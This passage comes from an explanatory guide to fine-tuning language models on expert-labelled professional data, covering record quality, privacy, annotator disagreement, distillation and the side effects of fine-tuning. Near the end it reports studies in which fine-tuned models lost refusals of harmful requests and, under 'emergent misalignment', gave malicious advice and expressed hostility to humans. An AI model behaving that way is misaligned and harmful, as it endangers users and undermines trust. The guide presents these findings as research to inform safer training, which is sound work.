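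Records also preserve mistakes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases of atypia (abnormal cells). When the same pathologist read an atypia slide twice, the two readings matched 53% of the time. A training set made from old pathology reports, each with one doctor's opinion, would therefore contain many borderline diagnoses that the same doctor might not repeat.

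A known outcome can correct some of this, but it doesn't always show whether the decision was good, since a bad clause may never cause a dispute and a careful loan may still go unpaid. Before training on records, a firm should have an expert review a random sample, count how many of the decisions the firm would still make, and discard records that follow a policy it has since changed.

### Confidentiality, privacy and ownership

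A firm doesn't automatically have the right to train on documents it holds. A law firm's contracts contain its clients' secrets, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason expert-labelled contract data are rare. They used about 400 contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator and 50 sets of terms published online. For some work, there are hardly any public records. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) looked for documents that companies would use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. They found almost none, perhaps because such documents are confidential or legally privileged, so they had a model write fictional ones.

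Hospitals face stricter rules. Under the HIPAA privacy rule in the United States, a hospital can de-identify a record either by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and record numbers, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Free-text notes are hard to de-identify because a rare disease and an unusual job can together identify a patient without a name. A model can memorise a small training set and repeat parts of it, so the hospital should restrict access to the trained model as carefully as it restricts access to the notes.

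*OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, an Outlook Business article relaying a Wired report, describes how OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI asked contractors for files from past or current jobs. They wanted both the finished work and the request that led to it, which together form a training input and output. According to Storyboard18, the files could be documents, presentations, spreadsheets or code, and contractors were to use a special tool to remove private and proprietary information before uploading them.

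Legal experts warned that this relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential. Removing names also doesn't change who owns the file, usually the former employer or its client. A pricing model can remain a trade secret even with every name deleted. A firm that buys examples should therefore ask the supplier where they came from and get a written guarantee that the supplier had the right to sell them.

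Contractors can also give away their own existing work. According to The Lowdown Blog, Mercor says its contract covers a worker's existing writing or code only if the worker uses it in a project. A lawyer who bases a sample answer on their own template therefore has reason to check how the contract treats the template.

A firm can use its records most safely by training an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no outsider sees the records. It may still need its clients' permission.

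### Volunteered data

Professionals sometimes volunteer to help make public datasets, as they did for MAUD. The Atticus Project, the non-profit they worked for, also helped make ACORD, a dataset for training and testing systems that search for contract clauses. Lawyers wrote 114 queries of the kind they would use when drafting, such as "indemnification of first party claims". Annotators then rated how well clauses answered each query, from 1 to 5 stars. Wang and colleagues estimate that the work would have cost over $1 million at $550 an hour for lawyers and $150 for others.

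The dataset has over 126,000 pairs of queries and clauses, but people rated only a small part. Most pairs match a query with a clause from an unrelated category and get one star automatically. About 3,000 clauses have two stars or more, so the estimate comes to over $300 for each of those, including the time to find them.

A second project, Learned Hands, turned the work into an online game. Law students and lawyers read posts from a legal advice forum and decided whether each raised a housing problem, a family problem or one of 14 other kinds of legal problem. A game suits short questions like these, but few volunteers will write 500 memos. Volunteers also prefer working on public problems to applying one firm's private rules. Their data are therefore more useful for a first round of training or a test than as a replacement for the firm's own labels.

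### Why experts disagree

Professionals don't always give consistent answers. For AIReg-Bench, six lawyers, law graduates and law students attended a training session on the AI Act. Three of them then read each of the 120 fictional documents and scored, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the system described complied with a given article. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha. In the worst case, a credit-scoring system got scores of 1, 5 and 5 for its risk management.

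Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who scored well below the others on average and one who scored well above. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both people's scores because dropping people after seeing the results can make a dataset look better than it is. A short trial before the main work might have revealed these habits early enough to discuss them.

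Personal habits mattered much less in HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in these judgements, while 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. About 77% of all judgements were "met", so much of the agreement would have happened by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, works out at roughly 0.36.

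One cause was missing information. Other physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently agreed well enough about how to answer when medicine has no clear answer, but they disagreed more when they had to guess what the patient meant. An organisation can reduce this kind of disagreement by adding the missing facts to the case, without changing the experts or the rules. The reduction will probably be small, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nearly all cases had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining variation came from individual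 physicians being inconsistent.

Discussion can help separate experts' mistakes from real disagreements. Nahum and colleagues had two experts independently check whether statements matched their source texts, then discuss the cases on which they differed. The experts resolved nearly all of them. In 69.3% of the changes, an expert who had called a statement consistent accepted that it contained a contradiction, which suggests that most of the disagreements came from details one person had missed.

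If an expert changes an answer after someone points to a line in the contract, the first answer was a mistake. If both lawyers have read the same lines, understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the difference may be legitimate. They may be thinking of different clients, only one of whom can absorb a loss. Discussion isn't a perfect test, because a junior lawyer may give way to a senior one who is wrong.

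### The Thomson workflow

Chen and colleagues recommend a procedure for getting consistent labels without taking much more of the experts' time. They designed it for reference answers used to check a model that grades, but training labels have to be consistent too.

1. Choose experts from the right branch of the profession.
2. Write shared guidelines. A language model can produce a draft, which people revise and the model then checks for common faults, such as vague definitions or missing edge cases.
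3. Have all the experts label the same small batch independently, discuss their differences and improve the guidelines. Fill this calibration batch with varied and difficult cases.
4. Have the experts label the full set independently.
5. Measure agreement, and return only the disputed cases to the experts for discussion.
6. Ask a neutral expert, chosen in advance, to settle any case on which two experts remain stuck.
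7. Use the reconciled labels, and add what the disputes revealed to the guidelines.

Suppose that, during calibration, two lawyers separately label a clause that allows assignment to an affiliate after notice. One flags it and the other doesn't, and they discover that the guidelines don't mention notice. Adding a sentence to the guidelines resolves the question for every later clause of that kind. If the lawyers had discussed the clause before labelling it, the more confident one might have persuaded the other, and nobody would have noticed the gap.

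Having experts discuss only the cases they disagree on saves a lot of time. If two experts disagree on 100 of 500 cases and each discussion takes ten minutes, they spend a combined 33 hours, compared with 167 hours to discuss all 500.

One calibration round may not be enough. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) reports that existing guidelines often fail because people interpret them differently, and that reaching high agreement usually takes several revisions of the guidelines. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, calls for repeating the trial until disagreement is acceptable, and doesn't treat the trial labels as usable data. When the rules changed in the tutoring project, the experts didn't revise labels they had already agreed on. Labels made under old rules can contradict later ones,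 so a firm that works this way should recheck its earliest labels before training.

### What training does with contradictory examples

When lawyers have flagged seven of ten nearly identical clauses, SFT teaches the model to give "flag" a probability of about 0.7. A system that always picks the more likely label will flag every such clause. One that picks labels at random according to their probabilities will flag about 70% of them, and may label the same clause differently each time it runs.

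After many passes over a small set of clauses, the model may instead memorise each clause's label, recognising the clause by an irrelevant detail such as a party's name.

Contradictory memos cause a less visible problem. If half the training memos recommend accepting a clause and half recommend rejecting it, the trained model may open a memo with either recommendation. Because each token depends on those before it, the rest of the memo is likely to argue for that recommendation rather than weigh both. Someone who reads only one memo will see no sign that the firm's lawyers disagree.

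More labels can compensate for random mistakes. For yes-or-no labels, if two experts make independent mistakes and disagree on a share D of cases, a rough rule from learning theory is that training needs this many times as many single labels as it would if every label were correct:

1 / (1 − 2D)

The factor is 1.25 at 10% disagreement, 1.8 at HealthBench's 22.5%, and 5 at 40%. Having two experts label everything at least doubles the cost. For training data, money is therefore better spent on single labels for more cases up to about 25% disagreement, and on second opinions above that. Test cases need second opinions at any level of disagreement. The rule doesn't cover habits like those of the two AIReg-Bench annotators, which more labels from the same people would only reinforce.

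A legitimate difference needs another solution. If lawyers accept a clause for large clients and reject it for small ones, adding the client's size to the input lets the model learn both answers. If two partners just have different tastes, the firm has to choose one answer for training. It can still record both in the test set, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest for medicine, so that a model's answer doesn't count as simply wrong when it matches a minority of experts.

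## Examples written by models and checked by experts

General language models can also write training examples, much faster than professionals can. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, reports that models such as GPT-4 wrote most of the data used for SFT of legal models. With this approach, an expert writes only a few examples, called seeds, for the model to imitate, and checks some of its output. This process is called distillation. The model that writes the examples is the teacher, and the model trained on them, usually a smaller one, is the student.

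### From 30 seeds to 10,000 examples

A typical pipeline has six steps.

1. An expert writes 10 to 50 seeds, each with an input and the right output.
2. The teacher gets a description of the task, a few of the seeds and an instruction such as "write a complex case from a software licence". It writes a new input and output. A program repeats this thousands of times, varying the seeds and the instruction.
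3. Another program discards examples that are malformed, unusually long or short, or nearly identical to earlier ones.
4. The expert reviews a sample of the rest.
5. The student trains on the seeds and the surviving examples.
6. The developers test the student on real cases that experts have labelled.

Experts can also help before the teacher starts, since correcting an instruction once takes much less work than correcting thousands of examples. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains clinical models, four clinicians reviewed trial questions and rewrote the prompts before the full run.

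Suppose an expert takes 15 minutes to write each of 30 seeds, five minutes to review each of 100 generated examples, and 15 minutes to label each of 200 test cases. The work would take about 66 hours and cost $9,875 at $150 an hour, with three-quarters of the time spent on the test cases. Writing 10,000 examples by hand, at the same 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours.

In *Machine Learning Without Data*, Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues report results from a pipeline built by their company, Distil Labs. The pipeline generates about 10,000 examples per task, because 5,000 gave worse results and 15,000 were no better. They describe no expert review. The table shows some of their results with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student.

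| Task | Teacher | Student, seeds only | Student, seeds and generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 85% | 81% | 92% |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 91% | 76% | 89.5% |
| Removing personal details | 85% | 73% | 87% |
| Answering questions from documents | 93% | 85% | 95% |
| Operating a pizza-ordering program | 50% | 21% | 70% |

The student model matched or beat its teacher on nine of ten public tests. But the figures come from a vendor, and most of the tests involve little professional judgement.

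### Expert data and generated data compared

An independent study in psychiatry found a clear advantage for expert data. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, used Spanish-language records from a Colombian hospital. A psychiatrist and a psychologist had marked symptoms such as guilt or delusions in these records. The researchers tested the same 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral-small, in several ways and reported F1 scores averaged over 109 symptoms and related concepts.

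| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 0.60 |
| Prompt with up to five examples per concept | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning on generated text, original labels | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on generated text, relabelled | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,477 clinician-annotated records | 0.86 |

The teacher model wrote sentences around phrases that the clinicians had marked. A sentence written to mention guilt often mentioned other symptoms too, but its label listed only guilt, so the student model learned to overlook the rest. The researchers then ran a pattern-matching program over the text, which raised the number of labelled mentions from 3,440 to 5,427 and the score from 0.49 to 0.79.

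This saved little expert time, because both the phrases and the pattern-matching program came from the clinicians' annotations of real records. But it helped the hospital protect patients' privacy. The teacher model was given no patient records, so the researchers could publish the student model without risking a leak.

In radiology the difference was smaller. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained identical models to find four kinds of term in chest X-ray reports, some on expert-labelled text and others on an equal amount of generated text. The models trained on generated text scored at most two F1 points lower. But the teacher model had worked from examples drawn from the full expert-labelled collection, which a firm starting from scratch wouldn't have.

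A second experiment is closer to such a firm's position. With only 50 expert-labelled reports, the model identified uncertain findings, such as "possible edema", with an F1 of 0.61. Adding 50 generated reports based on those 50 raised the F1 to 0.71, and adding 75 did no better. When the researchers added generated reports to the full expert set, scores fell by two to four points for three of the four kinds of term. Generated examples therefore seem most useful when expert ones are scarce.

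Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured what a few human examples add to a large generated set. They tested two non-professional tasks, checking claims against a text and answering questions about one, and mainly used an older model, GPT-3.5, to generate examples. Replacing 90% of the human examples with generated ones usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. In a set of 5,000, including 125 human examples reliably improved the result. Adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding about 17,700 generated ones on one task and 1,200 on another. An organisation should therefore train on all its expert examples as well as using them as seeds.

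In *SAGE* (2026), a model trained on generated medical questions outperformed the same model trained on the original, human-curated sets. The generated answers came with explanations, and *SAGE* suggests that the original sets were not designed for this kind of training. The difference in performance probably reflects the explanations as much as whether a model or people produced the data.

### Models as annotators, 2024 to 2026

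A firm that already has thousands of real documents needs only the labels, but in 2024 models were poor at labelling in professional fields. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had four models label items from six expert-labelled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, using the datasets' written guidelines. Average accuracy ranged from 56.7% for GPT-3.5 to 67.8% for GPT-4o, and the researchers put the models about 35% behind the experts. That figure somewhat overstates the gap because it treats the experts' final labels as 100% correct, and another expert labelling the same items would not have matched all of them.

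*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results a year later, using five of the datasets and some newer models. The four models without extended reasoning averaged 64% to 69%, and models trained to reason at length were seldom significantly better. Letting three models discuss their labels helped, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether right or wrong.

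*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, November 2026) reports much higher agreement. The task was to audit the records of AI systems trading Chinese shares in a simulation. Two of the researchers, both with finance degrees, judged whether each trading report distorted its sources, ignored important facts, misstated the account or failed to fit the previous trade. Two outside practitioners helped settle disagreements. GPT-6 Pro agreed with the resulting consensus 93.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 91.6%, while the two researchers had agreed with each other 95.8% of the time.

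Comparing these numbers with the 2024 ones doesn't reliably show progress. The GPT-6 models were given 12 worked cases with reasons, whereas Tseng's team provided only guidelines. For the check on ignored facts, people had already listed the important facts, so the models only had to check whether a report addressed them. Checking a report against records is also a different skill from identifying the purpose of a passage in a court judgment, on which GPT-4o scored 44%. Almost every answer about whether a trade fitted the previous one was "coherent". GPT-6 Pro agreed with the consensus on 92.6% of these, but its kappa was only 0.38. The kappa between the two researchers was only 0.49.

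Giving old and new models the same tasks provides better evidence of progress. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same rules to texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and only an older, weaker model agreed less often. The questions all had two possible answers, and the students were trained in political science but were not specialists in all 14 subjects.

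Models still have difficulty with finer distinctions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, the study of tutoring transcripts, the models' combined labels matched the experts' only 57.8% of the time, even with rules that the experts had spent six months refining. Agreement reached 64.9%, the best result, when experts labelled cases on which the models disagreed and explained their labels, and a model then rewrote the rules. Models have probably become better annotators where the rules are explicit, but a firm can't assume that they will match its own specialists on judgements those specialists struggle to define. It can check by scoring a model on the 200 test cases it needs anyway.

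### Errors that survive review

A student model tends to inherit its teacher's consistent errors, which can be hard to spot because the text around them is fluent. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write questions and answers about hospital discharge summaries. When they reviewed some by hand, they found that the model had correctly identified a woman's haemoglobin level but called it low because it was below the normal range for men. To catch this, a reviewer would have to notice the patient's sex and know both ranges. The teacher also reduced ranges such as 60–70% to a single number.

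Missing labels are even easier to overlook, since nothing on the page looks wrong. Shetty and colleagues estimated that 23% to 53% of the terms that needed labels in their generated reports lacked them, depending on the kind of term, though their method may exaggerate this. For *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), experts accepted or rejected the billing codes attached to 100 generated charts. Reviewers who can only accept or reject codes cannot add any that the labelling process missed, so the review form should also include a space for missing labels.

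Reviewing a sample also leaves a lot of room for error. If an expert checks 100 of 10,000 examples and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 300 examples. Having several models label the same inputs can show which ones to check first. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* measures their disagreement as

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where n is the number of models and p is the share of them choosing each label. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all differ. With six models, a four-to-two split gives 0.36 and an even split among three labels gives 0.61. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement among models was concentrated on the texts that also divided people, so it is a useful guide to difficult cases. The expert should also check some cases at random, in case all the models make the same error.

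### Loss of variety

A teacher model given the same few seed examples every time tends to produce repetitive output. Among 42,498 of the questions generated for Woo and colleagues, 1,676 mentioned creatinine, a blood measurement used in one of the prompts. Another 666 asked about a six-minute walking test, but none of the notes contained the answer. Shetty and colleagues found that generated reports resembled one another more closely than real ones did.

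Changing the prompt helps add variety. *MeditronFO* draws five random questions from its source set for each new one, and Distil Labs varies the difficulty it asks for. But variety alone doesn't make generated data as good as human data. Ashok and May found fewer duplicates among the generated claims than among the human ones in all four of their claim-checking datasets, yet the human claims were still better for training.

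Rare cases are harder to cover. If an unusual clause appears in one contract in 500, a random set of 30 contracts has a 94% chance of missing it. The teacher may have learned about such clauses in pre-training, but it can't have learned how a particular firm treats them. Experts should therefore choose seeds that cover the firm's exceptions.

### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

The main objection to this approach is that the firm could just use the model that writes the examples. Training a student model on them may make the work cheaper without improving the judgement. Woo and colleagues calculate that answering 23 questions about each of 10,000 patients would cost $929 with their 8-billion-parameter student and $4,066 with the teacher. At that saving of about 1.4 cents per question, it would take roughly 720,000 questions to cover the $9,875 of expert time in the earlier example.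 Hospitals may also prefer a small model because they can run it on their own computers.

The reply is that checking can make the training data better than the teacher's ordinary output. If a share a of the teacher's examples are right, and the check keeps a share k of the right ones and w of the wrong ones, the share that are right afterwards is

a·k / (a·k + (1 − a)·w)

If 80% of the model-written examples are right, and experts keep 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, about 92% of the remaining examples are right. If experts keep right and wrong examples at the same rate, the figure stays at 80%.

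Golebiowski and colleagues credit their students' success partly to filtering out the teacher's mistakes, but their filters check length, format and similarity, and almost none of these checks can detect a wrong answer. A more likely reason, at least for classification tasks, is that their program chooses the category first and then prompts the teacher to write a text that fits it. The teacher can more easily write an obvious complaint about a lost bank card than classify an ambiguous one.

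A student model can also improve on its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random mistakes, because it can output the label the teacher gave most often in similar cases. Consistent mistakes remain until someone who knows the right answer removes them.

In Woo and colleagues' study, the student scored 89% and the teacher 76% on 1,000 of the teacher's own questions, with answers checked by people. Most of this gain came from questions that asked for a number or that the note couldn't answer. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the student scored 85% and the teacher 89%. The student also did better on human-labelled questions about eligibility for a trial of the drug apixaban (93.5% to 88.7%), but the teacher scored higher on an outside test made entirely by people. The student had learned the conventions of the task, but there is little sign that its medical judgement had improved. Improving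 that judgement would require an expert to correct the examples the teacher gets wrong, as Bridgewater's investors did with their vendors' labels.

### Developers' terms

Developers may also restrict what customers do with a model's output. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* reports that researchers excluded GPT-4 as a teacher because OpenAI's terms prohibit using its output to develop competing models. Woo and colleagues thought that deploying a model trained on GPT-4's output would probably break those terms, so they used an open-weight teacher instead. A lawyer would need to judge whether a hospital's model for reading records competes with OpenAI.

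OpenAI's guide describes distillation as refining a prompt for a large model such as GPT-4.1, saving the answers that meet the customer's criteria, and training GPT-4.1 mini on them. But this requires the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is closing. A firm starting now will probably need an open-weight teacher model and should read its licence first. It should also record which model wrote each example, so that it can remove those examples if the terms forbid their use.

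## What fine-tuning on a small set can damage

A fine-tuned model can improve at its own task while getting worse in ways nobody tested. A contract model might label clauses more accurately but recite one client's contract to another client, make up case names, or answer dangerous requests that the original model refused. These failures don't lower its score on the firm's test clauses, so the firm has to test for them separately.

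### Memorising the examples

In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to a few hundred problems from a university mathematics competition. Their first run lasted 1,000 steps of four examples each, to see when the model would overfit.

| Training steps | Training loss | Validation loss |
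|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

Validation loss was lowest at step 200, after one or two passes over the data. By step 1,000 the model typically gave the right next token a probability of 99.6% in the training solutions, but in unseen solutions that probability had fallen from 69% to 44%. The model memorised the training solutions even though LoRA trained only 0.15% of the weights.

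Overfitting harmed the model's answers less than its loss. The overfitted model solved 67.6% of the competition problems, compared with 69.4% for models stopped at step 200 and 64.7% for the original model. These problems apparently included the ones in the training set, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models solve new problems. On the separate MATH500 test, the models stopped early scored 73.1% and the original scored 70.1%.

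Kopiczko and colleagues, who got better results from many passes over long solutions, suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every training token correctly. Even with that kind of data, this rule can allow too many passes. With the same total number of updates, their smallest model averaged 29.1% after 8 passes but 12.4% after 128. A firm should save a copy of the model after each pass and choose the one whose answers to validation cases score best, since neither training loss nor validation loss is a reliable guide by itself.

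Early stopping also does little for confidentiality. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that models memorise a lot of text word for word in the early passes, before validation scores show that training should stop. In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers tested for this by giving a model the start of a training document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. A firm can run the same test with its contracts, but removing clients' names before training is safer than relying on it.

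### Facts the model doesn't know

Experts' full answers usually include facts, some of which may be new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on short factual questions and varied the share that it couldn't already answer. Accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked when the model had fit most of the examples it could already answer and only a few of the others, then declined as it fit the rest.

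The researchers summarised the effect with a formula for accuracy on new questions, in percentage points:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the set is unknown facts and the model learns all of them, the formula predicts a loss of about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Learning unknown facts about some kinds of relationship, such as where a place is, also increased mistakes about others, such as who founded a company.

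Newer models have the same problem. For *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model had known fell from 93% to 78%. When they trained it only on known facts, it ended at 96%. LoRA barely helped, but two other remedies did:

- Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, kept accuracy at 93%. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.
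- Penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of a copy saved after the first pass limited the fall to about 2 points. The model still learned the new facts.

Most of the damage seems to come from the model confusing similar names. Teaching it that an invented town called "Bergadena" is in Greece caused it to make mistakes about real cities. When random codes replaced the names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts.

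The danger for a firm is greatest when the training examples are memos or other full answers, because these can state facts the model doesn't know, such as the firm's unpublished policy on assignment to competitors. A label such as "flag" adds no such fact. Training on a memo that states the policy teaches the model to state firm policies that aren't in its input. The expert should include the policy in the input, so that the model learns to apply what it reads and the firm can supply the current policy whenever it uses the model.

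If the fact can't go in the input, the firm can remove the example or change the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown facts did not reduce accuracy at the best stopping point and prevented most of the later decline. When they instead replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered only 59% of new questions but got 62% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%. A law firm would probably accept losing some right answers to avoid that many wrong ones.

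The firm shouldn't remove every fact the model is unsure of. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right produced better results (43.6%) than training on facts it always got right (40.5%).

### Loss of other skills

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on three tasks. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A negative loss means the other skills improved slightly.

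| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
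| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model has just written, so it mostly strengthens behaviour the model already has. SFT trains on text from another source, in this case a larger Llama model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, and that forgetting depended on how far training moved the model's answers from its original ones.

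Fine-tuning can damage a model even when the example answers are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that training also fits the style of the examples, which can change decisions that were right before fine-tuning.

But much of the loss in the table came from the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. With settings like the original ones, SFT gained 9.3 points on the task and lost 33.0 on other skills. They then used smaller batches and a fifth of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. With these settings, SFT gained 12.1 points on the task and 0.6 on other skills, about as good a result as reinforcement learning achieved. On a much smaller model, reinforcement learning kept its advantage.

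Gentler settings don't always prevent the loss of other skills. Joshi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,501 US bar exam questions, with explanations written by another model. The settings with the best balance of gains and losses raised its bar exam score from 49.7% to 73.0% but lowered its average on nine other skills by 9.9 points. When they limited that loss to 2 points, the exam score rose by only 7.3 points. Some of the larger gain probably came from recall, since many test questions were rewordings of training questions.

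| Skill | Before bar exam training | After |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 72.3% | 52.9% |
| Following instructions | 73.3% | 50.4% |
| Programming | 60.1% | 45.4% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 77.2% | 65.2% |

Scores fell most on tests where the model has to write its own answer. General-knowledge scores did not fall, so a firm that checked only those would have missed the damage. Neither the training loss nor how far the weights moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

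If a model only labels clauses, it matters little whether it can still program. Losing old skills is a bigger problem when one request needs both old and new ones. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general skills and gives the example of a mathematics problem whose answer must be in lowercase. A model that solves the problem but doesn't follow the instruction still fails. Likewise, a contract model might find the right clause but not quote it exactly when asked to.

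### Truthfulness and refusals after training in three professions

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used LoRA to train three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data, with 9,502 to 15,000 examples per field. He tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions to which models often give fluent but false answers, and on 200 plainly harmful requests. He also compared three other training methods, for a total of 216 runs, three for each combination.

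The table shows ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered data for the two models that usually refused harmful requests.

| Model and field | Change in TruthfulQA score | Harmful requests not refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | −6.9 points | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, law | −0.8 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | −5.6 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | −2.6 | 8.5% | 13.3% |
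| Llama 3.2 1B, law | +2.2 | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | +2.1 | 8.5% | 11.2% |

The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before training, and its truthfulness changed by 2 points at most. Adding misleading sentences to the training data made no consistent difference.

Gemma's result in healthcare is the clearest warning, because the number of requests it failed to refuse rose from 3 to about 24 out of 200. Most of the other increases were only a few requests and could be due to chance. The training sets were also much larger than the few hundred examples a firm might commission, and the models were far smaller than those most firms would use.

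A scoring error nearly caused a false alarm. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't", but the first version of the program missed phrases with curly apostrophes. By that count, Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training, when the correct figure was 10%. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers before trusting an automatic count.

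### Harmless data, flawed data and safety examples

Other researchers had already found that harmless training data can weaken refusals. One explanation, which Paramkusham cites, is that whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. A set of medical questions that are all answered directly contains no refusals, so training on it could easily change how the model begins its answers.

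Flawed training answers can also change a model's behaviour outside the domain they cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Training on similar code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, did not have this effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar misbehaviour in models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

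These results are a good reason to have a professional check a large batch of professional advice before training on it, especially if another model wrote it. They don't show that a few honest mistakes by an expert would make a model malicious, because those training sets consisted of harmful answers.

One precaution is to add examples of the model refusing harmful requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a few hundred such examples, about 3% of a general training set, made models substantially safer. Adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. It isn't clear how this applies to a set of 400 examples, where 3% is only 12 and a few hundred would nearly double the set.

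The choice of safety examples matters at least as much as their number. Paramkusham added up to 5,000 answers from a collection of preferred chatbot responses to the professional data. For the two models that usually refused harmful requests, the share they did not refuse rose by a further 9.6 percentage points on average, and by 45 points for Gemma in healthcare. Most of the added answers were helpful replies, not refusals, so they probably taught the models to comply. Training Gemma on these answers alone raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

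The results also varied widely between runs. In three runs that fine-tuned Gemma on financial data and differed only in their random starting points, the model failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of harmful requests. A firm that adds safety examples should therefore use actual refusals, include some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and test the copy of the model it will use.

### What to measure before and after training

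The firm should run these checks on the original model first, then on each copy it might use. Most of the checks take little expert time because public tests exist.

- **Recall of training text.** Give the model the first half of some training documents and look for exact continuations.
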